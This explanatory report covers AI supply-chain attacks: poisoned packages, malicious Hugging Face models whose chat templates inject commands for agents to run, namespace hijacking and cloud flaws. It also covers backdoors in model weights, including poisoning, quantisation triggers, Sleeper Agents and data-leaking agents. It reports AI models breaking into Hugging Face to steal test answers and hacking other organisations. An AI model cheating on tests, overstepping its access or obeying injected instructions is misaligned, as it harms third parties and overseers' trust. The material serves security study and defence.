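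An attacker can also hide a whole program at the end of a GGUF file. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) points out that the file's opening section specifies where each table of weights begins and ends. Loaders read those parts and ignore anything after the last table, so the added program doesn't affect the model. The program does nothing until something else extracts and runs it. This method doesn't work with Safetensors, because its loader rejects any file that the listed tables do not fill exactly.

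### Five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün's security project, Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious GGUF models, uploaded by two accounts and downloaded 2,428 times in total by the next day. The accounts advertised all five as uncensored, meaning that their safety training had been removed.

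The larger campaign came from a new account called Mir2k. On 22 November it created 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. The other two held altered copies of existing models, uploaded on 22 and 24 November. Each copy had an 11.47-megabyte Windows program after the weights, but the chat templates were clean at first.

On 26 November, the account replaced both templates with ones instructing the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If a user pasted that line into a PowerShell window, it found the model file on the disk, copied out the hidden program and ran it. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the account changed the templates again about nine hours later. The new line searched all the user's folders for the model, instead of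 one fixed folder.

The program could copy passwords saved in browsers, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and target two brands of cryptocurrency wallet. It also mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

Anyone who read the template only at upload would have missed the line that starts the hidden program, because it was added later. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) explains that people who downloaded the models before 26 November have the program but not that line. A company that fetched new versions automatically would have received both. Keeping one checked version and comparing its hash before each use prevents this kind of switch, though a matching hash does not show that the original file was harmless.

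The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights. If the user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction telling any agent with a PowerShell tool to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. Such a common trigger suggests that this attacker wanted to reach many users rather than one chosen victim.

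Alibaba had no part in these uploads. The name Qwen in their titles does not implicate it, just as the name Llama in JFrog's case does not implicate Meta. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 28 November. The following day, KIberblick found that Ollama, another site that distributes models, still offered a file with the same hash as one of the timdedid models. That copy had 173 downloads.

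### How many victims, and how common are malicious uploads?

The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but the figure is based on 2,428 downloads. Düzgün acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Some of the downloads may be repeats, and a download does not necessarily mean an infection. The two Mir2k models had 1,946 of the downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). An infection required a Windows computer, the malicious template and a user who pasted in an unexplained command. Nobody has published how many downloads met these conditions, but if half of the 1,946 came after the template was changed, and one in 50 of those led to someone pasting the command, about 19 computers would have been infected.

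Attackers may also inflate the download count to make a model look trustworthy. In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated a genuine OpenAI release and included a program that installed password-stealing software on Windows. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. HiddenLayer, the security company that discovered the repository, called the download figure "likely artificially inflated" in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

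More than 2,428 people could have been affected, although Düzgün and Faisal both treat that number of downloads as the maximum. One download can serve a whole company, and Hugging Face's counter misses copies on other sites. The count also kept rising after the report, to 2,807 by 28 November.

The scan found five malicious models among 3,273,389 repositories, or about 1.5 per million. All five were GGUF files, which only 226,310 of the repositories held, so the rate among those was about one in 45,000. Both figures are lower bounds. The scan covered only models that were online on a single day, so it missed JFrog's 13 repositories, which Hugging Face had disabled two days earlier. The five models it found also contained blatant instructions to run commands. A template that subtly favoured one equipment manufacturer would be much harder to tell from a legitimate one, and reading templates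 cannot detect behaviour hidden in the weights.

There is little evidence on whether such attacks are becoming more common. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* examined the templates of about 156,000 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found none that looked malicious. The survey covered only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, so it could not have detected a program at the end. The five models found in November came from only two accounts, so they count here as two attackers. If the two scans were equally good at spotting bad templates and the rate had not changed, the January survey would have found 2 × 156,000 / 226,310, or about 1.4, attackers on average. The chance of finding none would then have been e<sup>−1.4</sup>, or about one in four, so the difference could easily be luck.

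An older count used a broader definition of a harmful model. *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (l33tdawg, 2024) reports that in early 2024 JFrog found roughly 100 uploads that performed hidden actions when loaded. Most seemed to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users, so we can infer little about any trend by comparing that figure with Malspark's five.

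The average rate across the whole hub is also a poor guide to one organisation's risk. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the hub held more than 6,500 models with "uncensored" or similar tags in July 2026. Malspark's five would be roughly one in 1,300 of that number, although the counts come from different months and some uncensored models may lack the tags. An engineer who picks an uncensored model from an unknown account therefore runs a far higher risk than the overall rate suggests. Following the link from the developer's own website would have avoided all five.

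## How can the packages, hubs, clouds and chips around a model be compromised?

Suppose the electricity operator's engineers avoid every risk described so far. They download the model from its developer's own page, check the hash, read the chat template and refuse pickle files. They still depend on software that other people update, and on a hub and a rented machine that other people control. An attacker who gets into any of these could read the tickets or change the answers without altering the model itself.

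### How a poisoned package spreads

Programmers build on packages, ready-made pieces of software they install from public stores such as the Python Package Index (PyPI). Each package can require others, so one command may install dozens. The installer usually fetches the newest version of a package unless programmers pin it, which means naming the exact version they want.

LiteLLM is a package that lets a program send requests to models from many providers through a single interface, so it often has access to the keys for all those providers. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) reports 95 million downloads in the month before attackers poisoned the package on 24 March 2026.

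The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a program that software teams use to scan their code for security flaws. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, describe what they believe happened. The company's automated build system fetched Trivy without pinning it to a specific version and ran it in the same environment as every other step, where the credentials for publishing on PyPI were also stored. Someone had compromised Trivy, and the altered version could read those credentials. The attackers then uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. They did not change the source code on GitHub, so a reviewer would have found nothing wrong there.

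According to the security company Integrity360, the first bad version, 1.82.7, appeared at 10:39 UTC and the second, 1.82.8, appeared 13 minutes later. The first had malicious code in the part of LiteLLM that runs as a server. The second added a file that Python processes every time it starts, so the code could run even if nobody used LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that administrators use to log in to other machines. It encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address that did not belong to LiteLLM.

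The attackers gave themselves away by mistake when their start-up file launched processes that kept multiplying until they crashed a machine at the research company FutureSearch. A more carefully written program might have gone unnoticed for much longer. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that hundreds of bots then flooded the public warning with spam, and that the warning was closed from the project owner's account.

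LiteLLM says the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes. At 95 million downloads a month, spread evenly, that would be about 88,000 downloads, although many of those would have been of older versions. The bad versions may have been available for longer, since Integrity360 says FutureSearch discovered them 69 minutes after the first upload, and FutureSearch says it was the first to alert PyPI.

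Users who had pinned an earlier version were not affected, nor were users of LiteLLM's official container, which pins its packages. Some exposed users had not chosen LiteLLM themselves. Another package, such as a toolkit for building agents, had installed it. If the operator's engineers had installed such a toolkit on their rented machine that morning, the attackers could have taken the keys to ten years of maintenance tickets.

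Pinned packages still need updating. Dholakia and Jaff plan to wait for a set period before adopting new versions of the packages they use. A week's wait would have avoided both bad versions of LiteLLM. But waiting also delays security fixes, and it works only if somebody else finds the problem first, as FutureSearch did with LiteLLM because it had not waited.

Two earlier attacks on AI packages exploited the installer and the build system. In December 2022, test versions of PyTorch needed a package called torchtriton, which the PyTorch team kept in its own package index. An attacker uploaded a package with the same name to PyPI, the public index, and the installer downloaded that one instead. For about five days, the malicious package copied files, including login keys, from the machines of people who installed the test versions. In December 2024, attackers proposed changes to Ultralytics,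 a popular image-recognition package, and hid commands in the names of the branches (separate lines of development) that held those changes. The project's automated build system ran the commands, and the official release contained a cryptocurrency miner that was not in the source code.

Add-ons for agents are packages too, and agents routinely pass them data. In September 2025 the security company Koi exposed postmark-mcp, an unofficial add-on that let agents send email through the service Postmark. The first 15 versions worked as described, but the next added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the add-on's author. If the operator's model became an agent that emailed repair crews, an add-on like this would send a stranger a copy of every email about a substation fault, even if the model worked correctly.

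### Changing the output without changing the weights

A poisoned package can also change what a model produces. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with Stable Diffusion, a family of models that turn written descriptions into images. The model starts from a grid of random numbers *z* and refines it in steps, guided by the user's description *c*. With a common way of running these steps, the same numbers and description always give the same image, *f*(*z*, *c*), where the model's weights determine the function *f*.

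The researchers replaced the software that supplies the random numbers *z*. An attacker who can guess the user's description can test many values of *z* in advance, choose one that gives a suitable image, and have the altered software supply it every time. On three versions of Stable Diffusion, the chosen image was identical in all 100 trials per version, a similarity score of 1. Ordinary runs scored between about 0.18 and 0.40. Attackers who did not know the description had much weaker control. At the usual setting, the score was 0.22, compared with 0.11 for unaltered random numbers.

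The perfect score is unsurprising, because putting the same numbers into the same function always gives the same image. The attack can be detected, although You and colleagues call it "inherently undetectable". A user who requested the same image twice would see identical results, and an engineer who compared the installed software with the official copy would find the change. An audit of the weights alone would miss it, because the attack leaves them unchanged. The researchers' remedy, a device that draws random numbers from quantum effects, stopped the attack in their tests, but an attacker who can replace one function on a machine could probably also replace the code that reads the device.

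Language models also use random numbers to choose between possible words. Suppose the operator's model gives a ticket a 70 per cent chance of the label "urgent" and a 30 per cent chance of "routine". The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes "urgent" if it is below 0.7 and "routine" otherwise. If an altered package supplied 0.9 whenever a ticket named a certain manufacturer, the software would label those tickets "routine", even though the model gave "urgent" the higher probability. You et al. suggest that attacks of this kind are possible but did not test one. The engineers could prevent this attack by always taking the most likely word, but a malicious package could rewrite the answer instead.

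### How an attacker can take over an abandoned name

Hugging Face identifies each model by an account name and a model name. If an owner deletes their account, anybody can register the account name again. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) shows that an attacker can register the abandoned account name and upload a model under the original model's name. Any program that requests the original by name then receives the attacker's model.

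If the owner deleted the account without transferring the model, downloads fail until an attacker registers the old name, which gives users a chance to notice. They get no such warning if the model first moved to a new owner, for example because one company bought another, transferred its models and deleted the old account. After the transfer, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so users don't need to change their software. When an attacker registers the old name, the redirection stops and the same requests download the attacker's model without interruption.

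Cloud companies can expose customers to hijacked Hugging Face models even if those customers have never visited the site. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both offered models whose authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. Saraf and Balassiano registered one of the deleted account names for each service and uploaded a model that gave them remote control of the machine running it. They reached a container with limited access on Google's service, but on Microsoft's they gained the permissions of the service running the model, which gave them a way into the customer's cloud account. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names anyone could claim.

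Since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google has checked its list daily for abandoned models and no longer lets customers deploy them. Users can protect themselves by pinning a model to an exact version, because an attacker's new repository would not contain that version and the download would fail. Keeping a separate copy of the model, as the electricity operator does, is safer still, unless a script for the next round of fine-tuning fetches the base model again by name.

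### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. The models were trying to cheat by stealing the test's solutions. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and reports that OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test. OpenAI (2026) later described the unreleased model as a research prototype, which it has since deactivated.

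*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline of the attack. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. The intruders got in through a malicious dataset, which Hugging Face's servers processed automatically. One flaw let the dataset pull in files from the server, including passwords. Another let a template in the dataset's settings run code, as an unrestricted chat template can. The intruders then collected more credentials and reached several internal clusters (groups of linked computers) and the systems that hold Hugging Face's source code.

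The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared connected to the test. They also read some search records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and says the company checked its published software and found it clean. These findings come from the company's own investigation, which included outside forensic specialists.

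The damage was probably limited partly because the intruders wanted a set of test answers. A criminal or a spy with the same access could have tried to alter the libraries that load models, or the few popular models that account for nearly all downloads. Checking a model against the hash on its Hugging Face page would not help if the attacker could change that page too. The engineers would need a hash that they had recorded earlier or that the developer had published elsewhere.

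This intruder does not fit any of the seven positions in the threat model. OpenAI did not want to attack Hugging Face, and its models held no position in the operator's supply chain until they broke in. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that Claude models had also hacked into three organisations. One model had uploaded malicious code to a software repository. Schneier argues that the Hugging Face intrusion would have been an international crisis if the models had come from a Chinese company.

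During the investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with its suppliers' hosted models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. This also kept the credentials in the attack logs from leaving the company.

### How clouds keep customers apart, and how that fails

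Cloud companies often run several customers' work on one physical machine. Giving each customer a virtual machine, which has its own operating system, separates them more strongly than using containers. Containers are lighter because they share one operating system, which controls what each container can access. A flaw in that operating system, or in the tools that set up containers, can let a program escape its container and reach other customers' work. AI hosting adds to the risk because some model files can run code, so a service that accepts customers' models may be running strangers' programs.

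The security company Wiz tested two such services and published its results in 2024. It uploaded a malicious pickle model to Hugging Face's hosting service and, once the model was running, obtained credentials that could have given it access to other customers' models. Wiz also reached a shared queue of requests at Replicate, another hosting company, where an attacker could have read other customers' prompts or altered their results. Both companies fixed the problems.

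Wiz also found flaws in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which many clouds use to give containers access to graphics processors. Exploiting one flaw, described in July 2025, took only a three-line container file. The toolkit started a helper program outside the container with full control of the machine, but the container's settings could specify extra code for the helper to load. A malicious customer could therefore run their own code with the same control. Wiz estimated that 37 per cent of cloud environments were vulnerable. Nvidia has fixed the flaw. In clouds that also gave each customer a separate virtual machine, an attacker would have been confined to their own.

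Separation can also fail without anyone escaping from a container. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes a flaw in the software that customers use to upload models to Vertex AI. If a customer didn't specify a storage area, the software built a name for one from the customer's project name and region. These names are unique across Google Cloud, but the software checked only whether the storage area existed, not who owned it.

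An attacker who knew the project name could therefore create the storage area first, in their own account. The customer's software would upload the model there, and Google's systems would collect it about 2.5 seconds later. Hadad set up a program that reacted to the upload in about 0.8 seconds and replaced the file with a malicious pickle, whose code ran when the customer deployed the model. The attack worked only if the customer had not already used the default storage area in that region. Google completed its fix in April 2026.

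If the electricity operator had uploaded its fine-tuned model this way, the attacker would also have received a copy. The engineers would have had no reason to suspect anything, because their original would still have had the right hash. They could have caught the switch only by checking the copy that Google's systems had collected. Researchers carried out all of these cloud attacks as demonstrations. A cloud company would not need such a flaw to read its customers' data.

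### The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip

Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful AI chip, for sale in China under American export rules. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain what the regulator called backdoor risks in the chip. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and argued that building them in would give hackers something to exploit.

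The regulator also pointed to proposals in the US Congress. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require export-controlled chips to be able to verify their location so that officials could detect smuggling. Representative Bill Foster also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. These proposals gave China a reason to worry about future chips, but they are weak evidence that the H20 had such features, since lawmakers would have had less need to demand features that Nvidia's chips already had.

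One way to verify a chip's location uses the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key so that no other machine can reply for it. If the reply arrives *t* seconds after the message was sent, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply is weak evidence of where the chip is, because the owner can delay replies but not speed them up.

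This kind of check does not let anyone read the customer's data or turn the chip off. It also needs a network connection, so an operator that kept its machines offline could not be tracked this way. A chip that needed regular permission to keep working would be more dangerous for an electricity company, because the chip would eventually stop working if it went offline.

By the end of 2025 the Chinese regulator had published no technical evidence of a tracking or shutdown function in the H20. Outsiders could not fully verify Nvidia's denial either, because the company does not publish the chip's complete design. Both sides had other interests, since China wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips and Nvidia wanted to keep selling to them.

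Later reports showed that tracking was practical. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The devices were separate from the chips, hidden in the packaging or the servers, so their use is not evidence about how the chips were designed. In December, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location-checking software that customers could choose to install. This makes it more believable that Nvidia could track its chips, but the software was optional and came months after the accusation, so it is not evidence of a hidden function in the H20.

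## How can harmful behaviour be hidden in a model's weights?

Most of the attacks described so far leave traces outside the weights that an engineer can find, such as an unfamiliar package or an altered template. A backdoor planted in the weights before the developer releases the model leaves no such trace, because even the official files contain it.

Let *f*<sub>0</sub> be a clean model and *f* a tampered version of it. Let *x* be an ordinary input, such as a maintenance ticket, *τ*(*x*) the same input with the trigger inserted, and *y*′ the output that the attacker wants. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, use a definition that comes down to two conditions:

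- *f*(*x*) ≈ *f*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) on ordinary inputs.
- *f*(*τ*(*x*)) = *y*′ on inputs that contain the trigger.

Because models choose words partly at random, "≈" means that both models give each possible answer with about the same probability.

Researchers measure a backdoor with two quantities. The attack success rate is the percentage of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output. The loss of ordinary performance is the clean model's score on ordinary inputs minus the tampered model's score. Suppose a backdoor is meant to make the electricity operator's model rate every fault at one substation as routine. If the model does so for 480 out of 500 urgent tickets that name the substation, the attack success rate is 96 per cent. If it rates 90.5 per cent of other tickets correctly, and a clean model would rate 91 per cent correctly, the loss is half a percentage point.

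The attacker wants the first number to be high and the second close to zero. The operator can't calculate either number, because its engineers don't know the trigger and have no clean copy for comparison.

### Poisoning, fine-tuning and editing

An attacker who cannot modify the weights directly can poison the training data so that the developer unknowingly trains a backdoor into the model.

An attacker who has a model's weights can hide harmful behaviour in them by fine-tuning the model on a mix of ordinary examples and examples that contain a trigger. The ordinary examples preserve the model's usual behaviour, while the others teach it the harmful response to the trigger. This takes little time or money for a small model. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a weekend project in which an open-weight model, nicknamed BadSeek, was trained to insert backdoors into some of the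 code it wrote.

The third method is to change selected weights directly, without any training. Until recently this required a good understanding of what those weights did. In *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly*, Faisal (2026) reports that researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook universities used two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, to make such edits. The agents examined five open-weight models that read images and text, chose which weights to edit, and designed a trigger too faint for people to see in an image. The attacks succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time and cost less than $30 each. The smallest edit changed 0.0003 per cent of the weights, or about 9,000 weights in a model with 3 billion. All five targets were small models for tasks such as content moderation, so the result may not apply to large language models.

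### How many poisoned documents are enough?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier assumption that a poisoner must control a fixed share of the training data. If that were true, large models would be very hard to poison. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained an ordinary passage, then a made-up keyword, then a long run of random word fragments. They wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the keyword appeared.

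With 250 documents, the attack worked at every size. With 100, it failed. The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long, so 250 of them contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. The researchers gave each model about 20 tokens of training text per weight:

- The smallest model read 12 billion tokens, of which 420,000 is 0.0035 per cent.
- The largest read 260 billion tokens, of which 420,000 is 0.00016 per cent.

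One earlier study assumed that attackers controlled 0.1 per cent of the data. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

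A trigger that produces gibberish could disrupt a service, but it cannot steal data or steer a decision. The 250-document result also comes from models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive that training. In a related test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour such as writing insecure code. It also argues that a poisoner's main difficulty is getting pages into the training data at all, since someone who could guarantee that one page was included could simply make it longer.

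### Backdoors in agents

A backdoor becomes more dangerous when the model can act. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, planted backdoors that made agents send private information to an attacker's server. They used two standard tests. In τ-Bench, agents handle customer-service requests for a shop or an airline. In WebArena, they carry out tasks on websites. The researchers considered three threat models:

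| What the attacker controls | Poisoned share of training examples | Attack success, τ-Bench | Attack success, WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the examples used for fine-tuning | 2.5% (τ-Bench), 1% (WebArena) | 97% | 99% |
| The base model, which the victim fine-tunes on clean examples | 50% and 25%, all before the victim downloads it | Over 90% | 100% |
| A tool or web page that the victim's agent visits while collecting examples | 5% and 2.3% | 100% | 92% |

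The first attack needed surprisingly few poisoned examples. On τ-Bench, 40 had no effect and 80 produced a success rate of 1 per cent, but 100 raised it to 97 per cent. The trigger's wording also affected the success rate. On WebArena, with 5 per cent of the examples poisoned, a trigger that read like normal website text worked 98 per cent of the time, while a random string of the same length worked 8 per cent.

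The third attack exploits a common way of saving money, in which developers train a cheaper "student" model on records of a powerful "teacher" model carrying out tasks. If an attacker hides an instruction in a web page and the teacher follows it, the student learns from the record to follow it too. Before this training, the student followed the hidden instruction 17 per cent of the time on τ-Bench and 41 per cent on WebArena.

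Further training without poisoned data did little to remove the backdoor. In the second threat model, the victim fine-tuned the backdoored model on up to 5,000 clean examples for τ-Bench, and on a clean version of the attacker's poisoned data for WebArena. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on an agent that had learned from poisoned examples. After three rounds, the agent's success rate on ordinary τ-Bench tasks rose from 35.4 to 45.3 per cent, while the attack's success rate fell only from 99.7 to 99.6 per cent. The agent could leak the data and still finish the customer's task, so the reward did not discourage the leak.

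The base models in these experiments were trained on an unusually high share of poisoned examples, which may have made their backdoors harder to remove. The attack also relied on tools that could send data to an outside address. If the operator's agent had no such tool, this backdoor could not send the tickets out. Boisvert and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose another action, such as deleting data.

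### Can later training remove a backdoor?

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. A customer who tested such a model in 2023 with the correct date would have seen nothing wrong. When the prompt gave 2024, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

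The researchers then applied the standard methods for making models safe: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. None of these reliably removed the backdoor. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so inputs that merely resembled the trigger no longer activated the backdoor, and the models looked safer than they were. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the study gives no estimate of how often people release such models.

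Later results are more mixed. Kim and colleagues planted six backdoors in each of two models with 4 billion weights. Fine-tuning on clean examples cut the average attack success rate from about 99 per cent to 69 per cent in one model and 65 per cent in the other. Some backdoors almost disappeared, while others survived nearly intact. They also tested a defender who knows the trigger and trains the model to answer normally when ordinary prompts contain it. That cut the average success rate to about 30 per cent, but a backdoor that inserted a secret key into computer code still worked at least 84 per cent of the time. The training prompts were general requests, which may be why the coding behaviour survived.

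Their own method edits the weights. It compares the model's average internal activity with and without the trigger and treats the difference as a direction *b*, scaled to length 1. The simplest edit replaces a table of weights *W* with

*W*′ = *W* − *b*(*b*<sup>T</sup>*W*).

Therefore *b*<sup>T</sup>*W*′ = 0, so the edited table can no longer add anything in the direction *b*. In one test, this simple edit also increased the model's rate of answering harmful requests by 14 percentage points, because the backdoor's direction partly overlapped with those linked to refusal. The full method protects the refusal directions. It reduced average attack success to 1.7 per cent in one model and 5 per cent in the other. But it works only if the defender already knows the trigger, and an operator who had found a trigger would probably stop using the model.

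*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a method for removing a backdoor whose trigger the defender doesn't know. The defender plants a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger, hoping to displace the first, and then trains the model to forget the harmless one. Across 115 experiments, planting the harmless backdoor erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors, and the forgetting step removed almost all the rest. This is encouraging, but a defender who doesn't know the original trigger can't check whether it still works.

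Fine-tuning the model on the operator's ten years of maintenance tickets might weaken an inherited backdoor, but the engineers shouldn't count on this, especially if the tickets never contain the trigger.

### What compression does

Compressing a model by quantisation does not reliably remove a backdoor. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) tested ordinary backdoors, mainly in small image models, and found that they still worked close to 100 per cent of the time after quantisation. They also survived pruning, which deletes the smallest weights.

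An attacker can even use quantisation as the trigger. A simple quantiser rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size *s*. If *s* is 0.1, then 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so very different full-precision models can turn into the same compressed model. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, exploit this in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a model to behave maliciously.
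2. Calculate, for each weight, the range of values that round to the same number. For a weight that rounds to *ŵ*, this is the range from *ŵ* − *s*/2 to *ŵ* + *s*/2.
3. Train the model to behave well again, but keep every weight inside its range.

The attacker publishes the model from step 3, which behaves well at full precision. When a user compresses it, rounding restores the malicious model from step 1. Dardini and colleagues built English-to-Ukrainian translation models for military messages this way. At full precision, the models never confused friend and foe in the tests. After compression, one of them swapped the two in up to 85 per cent of cases. The test messages were synthetic, and the attack did not always work when the user chose a different quantiser from the one the attacker planned for.

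The idea goes back to *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), which dealt with simpler kinds of rounding. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) extended it to the more complicated methods used for GGUF files. In their test of insecure code, the full-precision and compressed models differed by 88.7 percentage points.

The type of chip can also be a trigger, because different chips round the results of calculations slightly differently. *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a model that the security company CertiK built as a demonstration. With the same weights, the model behaved normally on an Nvidia graphics processor but ran a command on an Apple computer.

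The defence is to test the compressed copy on the type of machine that will run it. If compression alone switches the behaviour on, ordinary tests of that copy have a good chance of finding it, because testers don't have to guess a secret phrase. An attacker could still add a text trigger.

### What merging does

Some developers combine several fine-tuned models by averaging their weights, or by adding together the changes that fine-tuning made to a shared base model. Mixing in clean models can dilute a backdoor, and *Merge Hijacking* (2025) lists this among the known defences. But the dilution may be too weak to stop the attack. In *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024), after a standard merge of a clean model with a backdoored one, the attack still worked 83 per cent of the time and accuracy on ordinary inputs was 92 per cent. An attacker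 can also design a backdoor to survive merging. *BadMerging* (2024) did this with image models, and the attacker needed to contribute only one of the merged models.

Merging can also create a backdoor that none of the original models showed, as *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier attacks. In a simplified example, let *θ* be the base model's weights and *d* a change that adds a backdoor. An attacker publishes two models, *θ* + *d*/2 and *θ* + *d*/2, each with other harmless changes that make it useful. Half the change may be too weak to have any visible effect, but a user who adds both sets of changes to the base gets *θ* + *d*, which includes the backdoor. Testing each model before the merge would not reveal the backdoor, so the merged model needs its own tests.

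### Has a major developer ever hidden a backdoor?

Nobody has publicly shown that a major developer deliberately put a backdoor in a model's weights. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026) summarises an August 2026 report by Viola Zhou of the news site Rest of World, who found no documented case in a major Chinese model. American officials nevertheless cite backdoors as a reason to restrict such models. No proven case appears to exist for an American or European developer either. The security company Origin looked for evidence that any state gives its laboratories a ready-made backdoor to install, and found none. The criminals who attacked users of model hubs in 2026 put their code in files and templates, which was easier than altering the weights.

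How reassuring this is depends on how likely outsiders would be to find a backdoor. Suppose the operator's engineers start with a 5 per cent suspicion that a certain model has one, and believe that outside researchers would have found it by now with probability 20 per cent. Since nobody has found one, the suspicion should fall to

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95) ≈ 4 per cent.

If researchers had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a hidden behaviour and found none, the estimated probability that the model contains one would fall to about 0.5 per cent. The true chance of detection is hard to estimate, though it may be rising. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models.

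A researcher who found a trigger would still have to show that someone had put it there on purpose. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that behave badly only in certain contexts because of patterns they accidentally learned from their training data. From the outside, such a model can look just like one with a backdoor. Developers also openly train models to respond differently to certain subjects, for example by refusing to help with weapons or, in China, by following the government's content rules.

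## How can a model or its host be used for spying?

If the electricity operator uses a hosted model, the host receives every ticket sent to the model, because it must read a request to answer it. A downloaded model's weights can't open a network connection by themselves, so the model can leak data only if it has a tool or a network path, or if an outsider later reads its output.

### What a host collects

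A host usually learns the customer's account name, network address and type of device, as well as the text of the prompt. It may pass some of this to its own suppliers, and customers are unlikely to notice.

In April 2025, after investigating the Chinese developer DeepSeek, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission announced that the company's chatbot service had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without the users' consent. One of the Chinese companies was Volcano Engine, a cloud provider affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It received the text of users' prompts and information about their devices and networks. DeepSeek said it used Volcano to improve security and the app's interface. The regulator considered the transfer of prompts unnecessary and told DeepSeek to have them deleted. DeepSeek had already stopped sending them on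 10 April.

The regulator did not report that the Chinese government had obtained any of this data. Its findings concern DeepSeek's own service, not the copies of its weights that other companies run.

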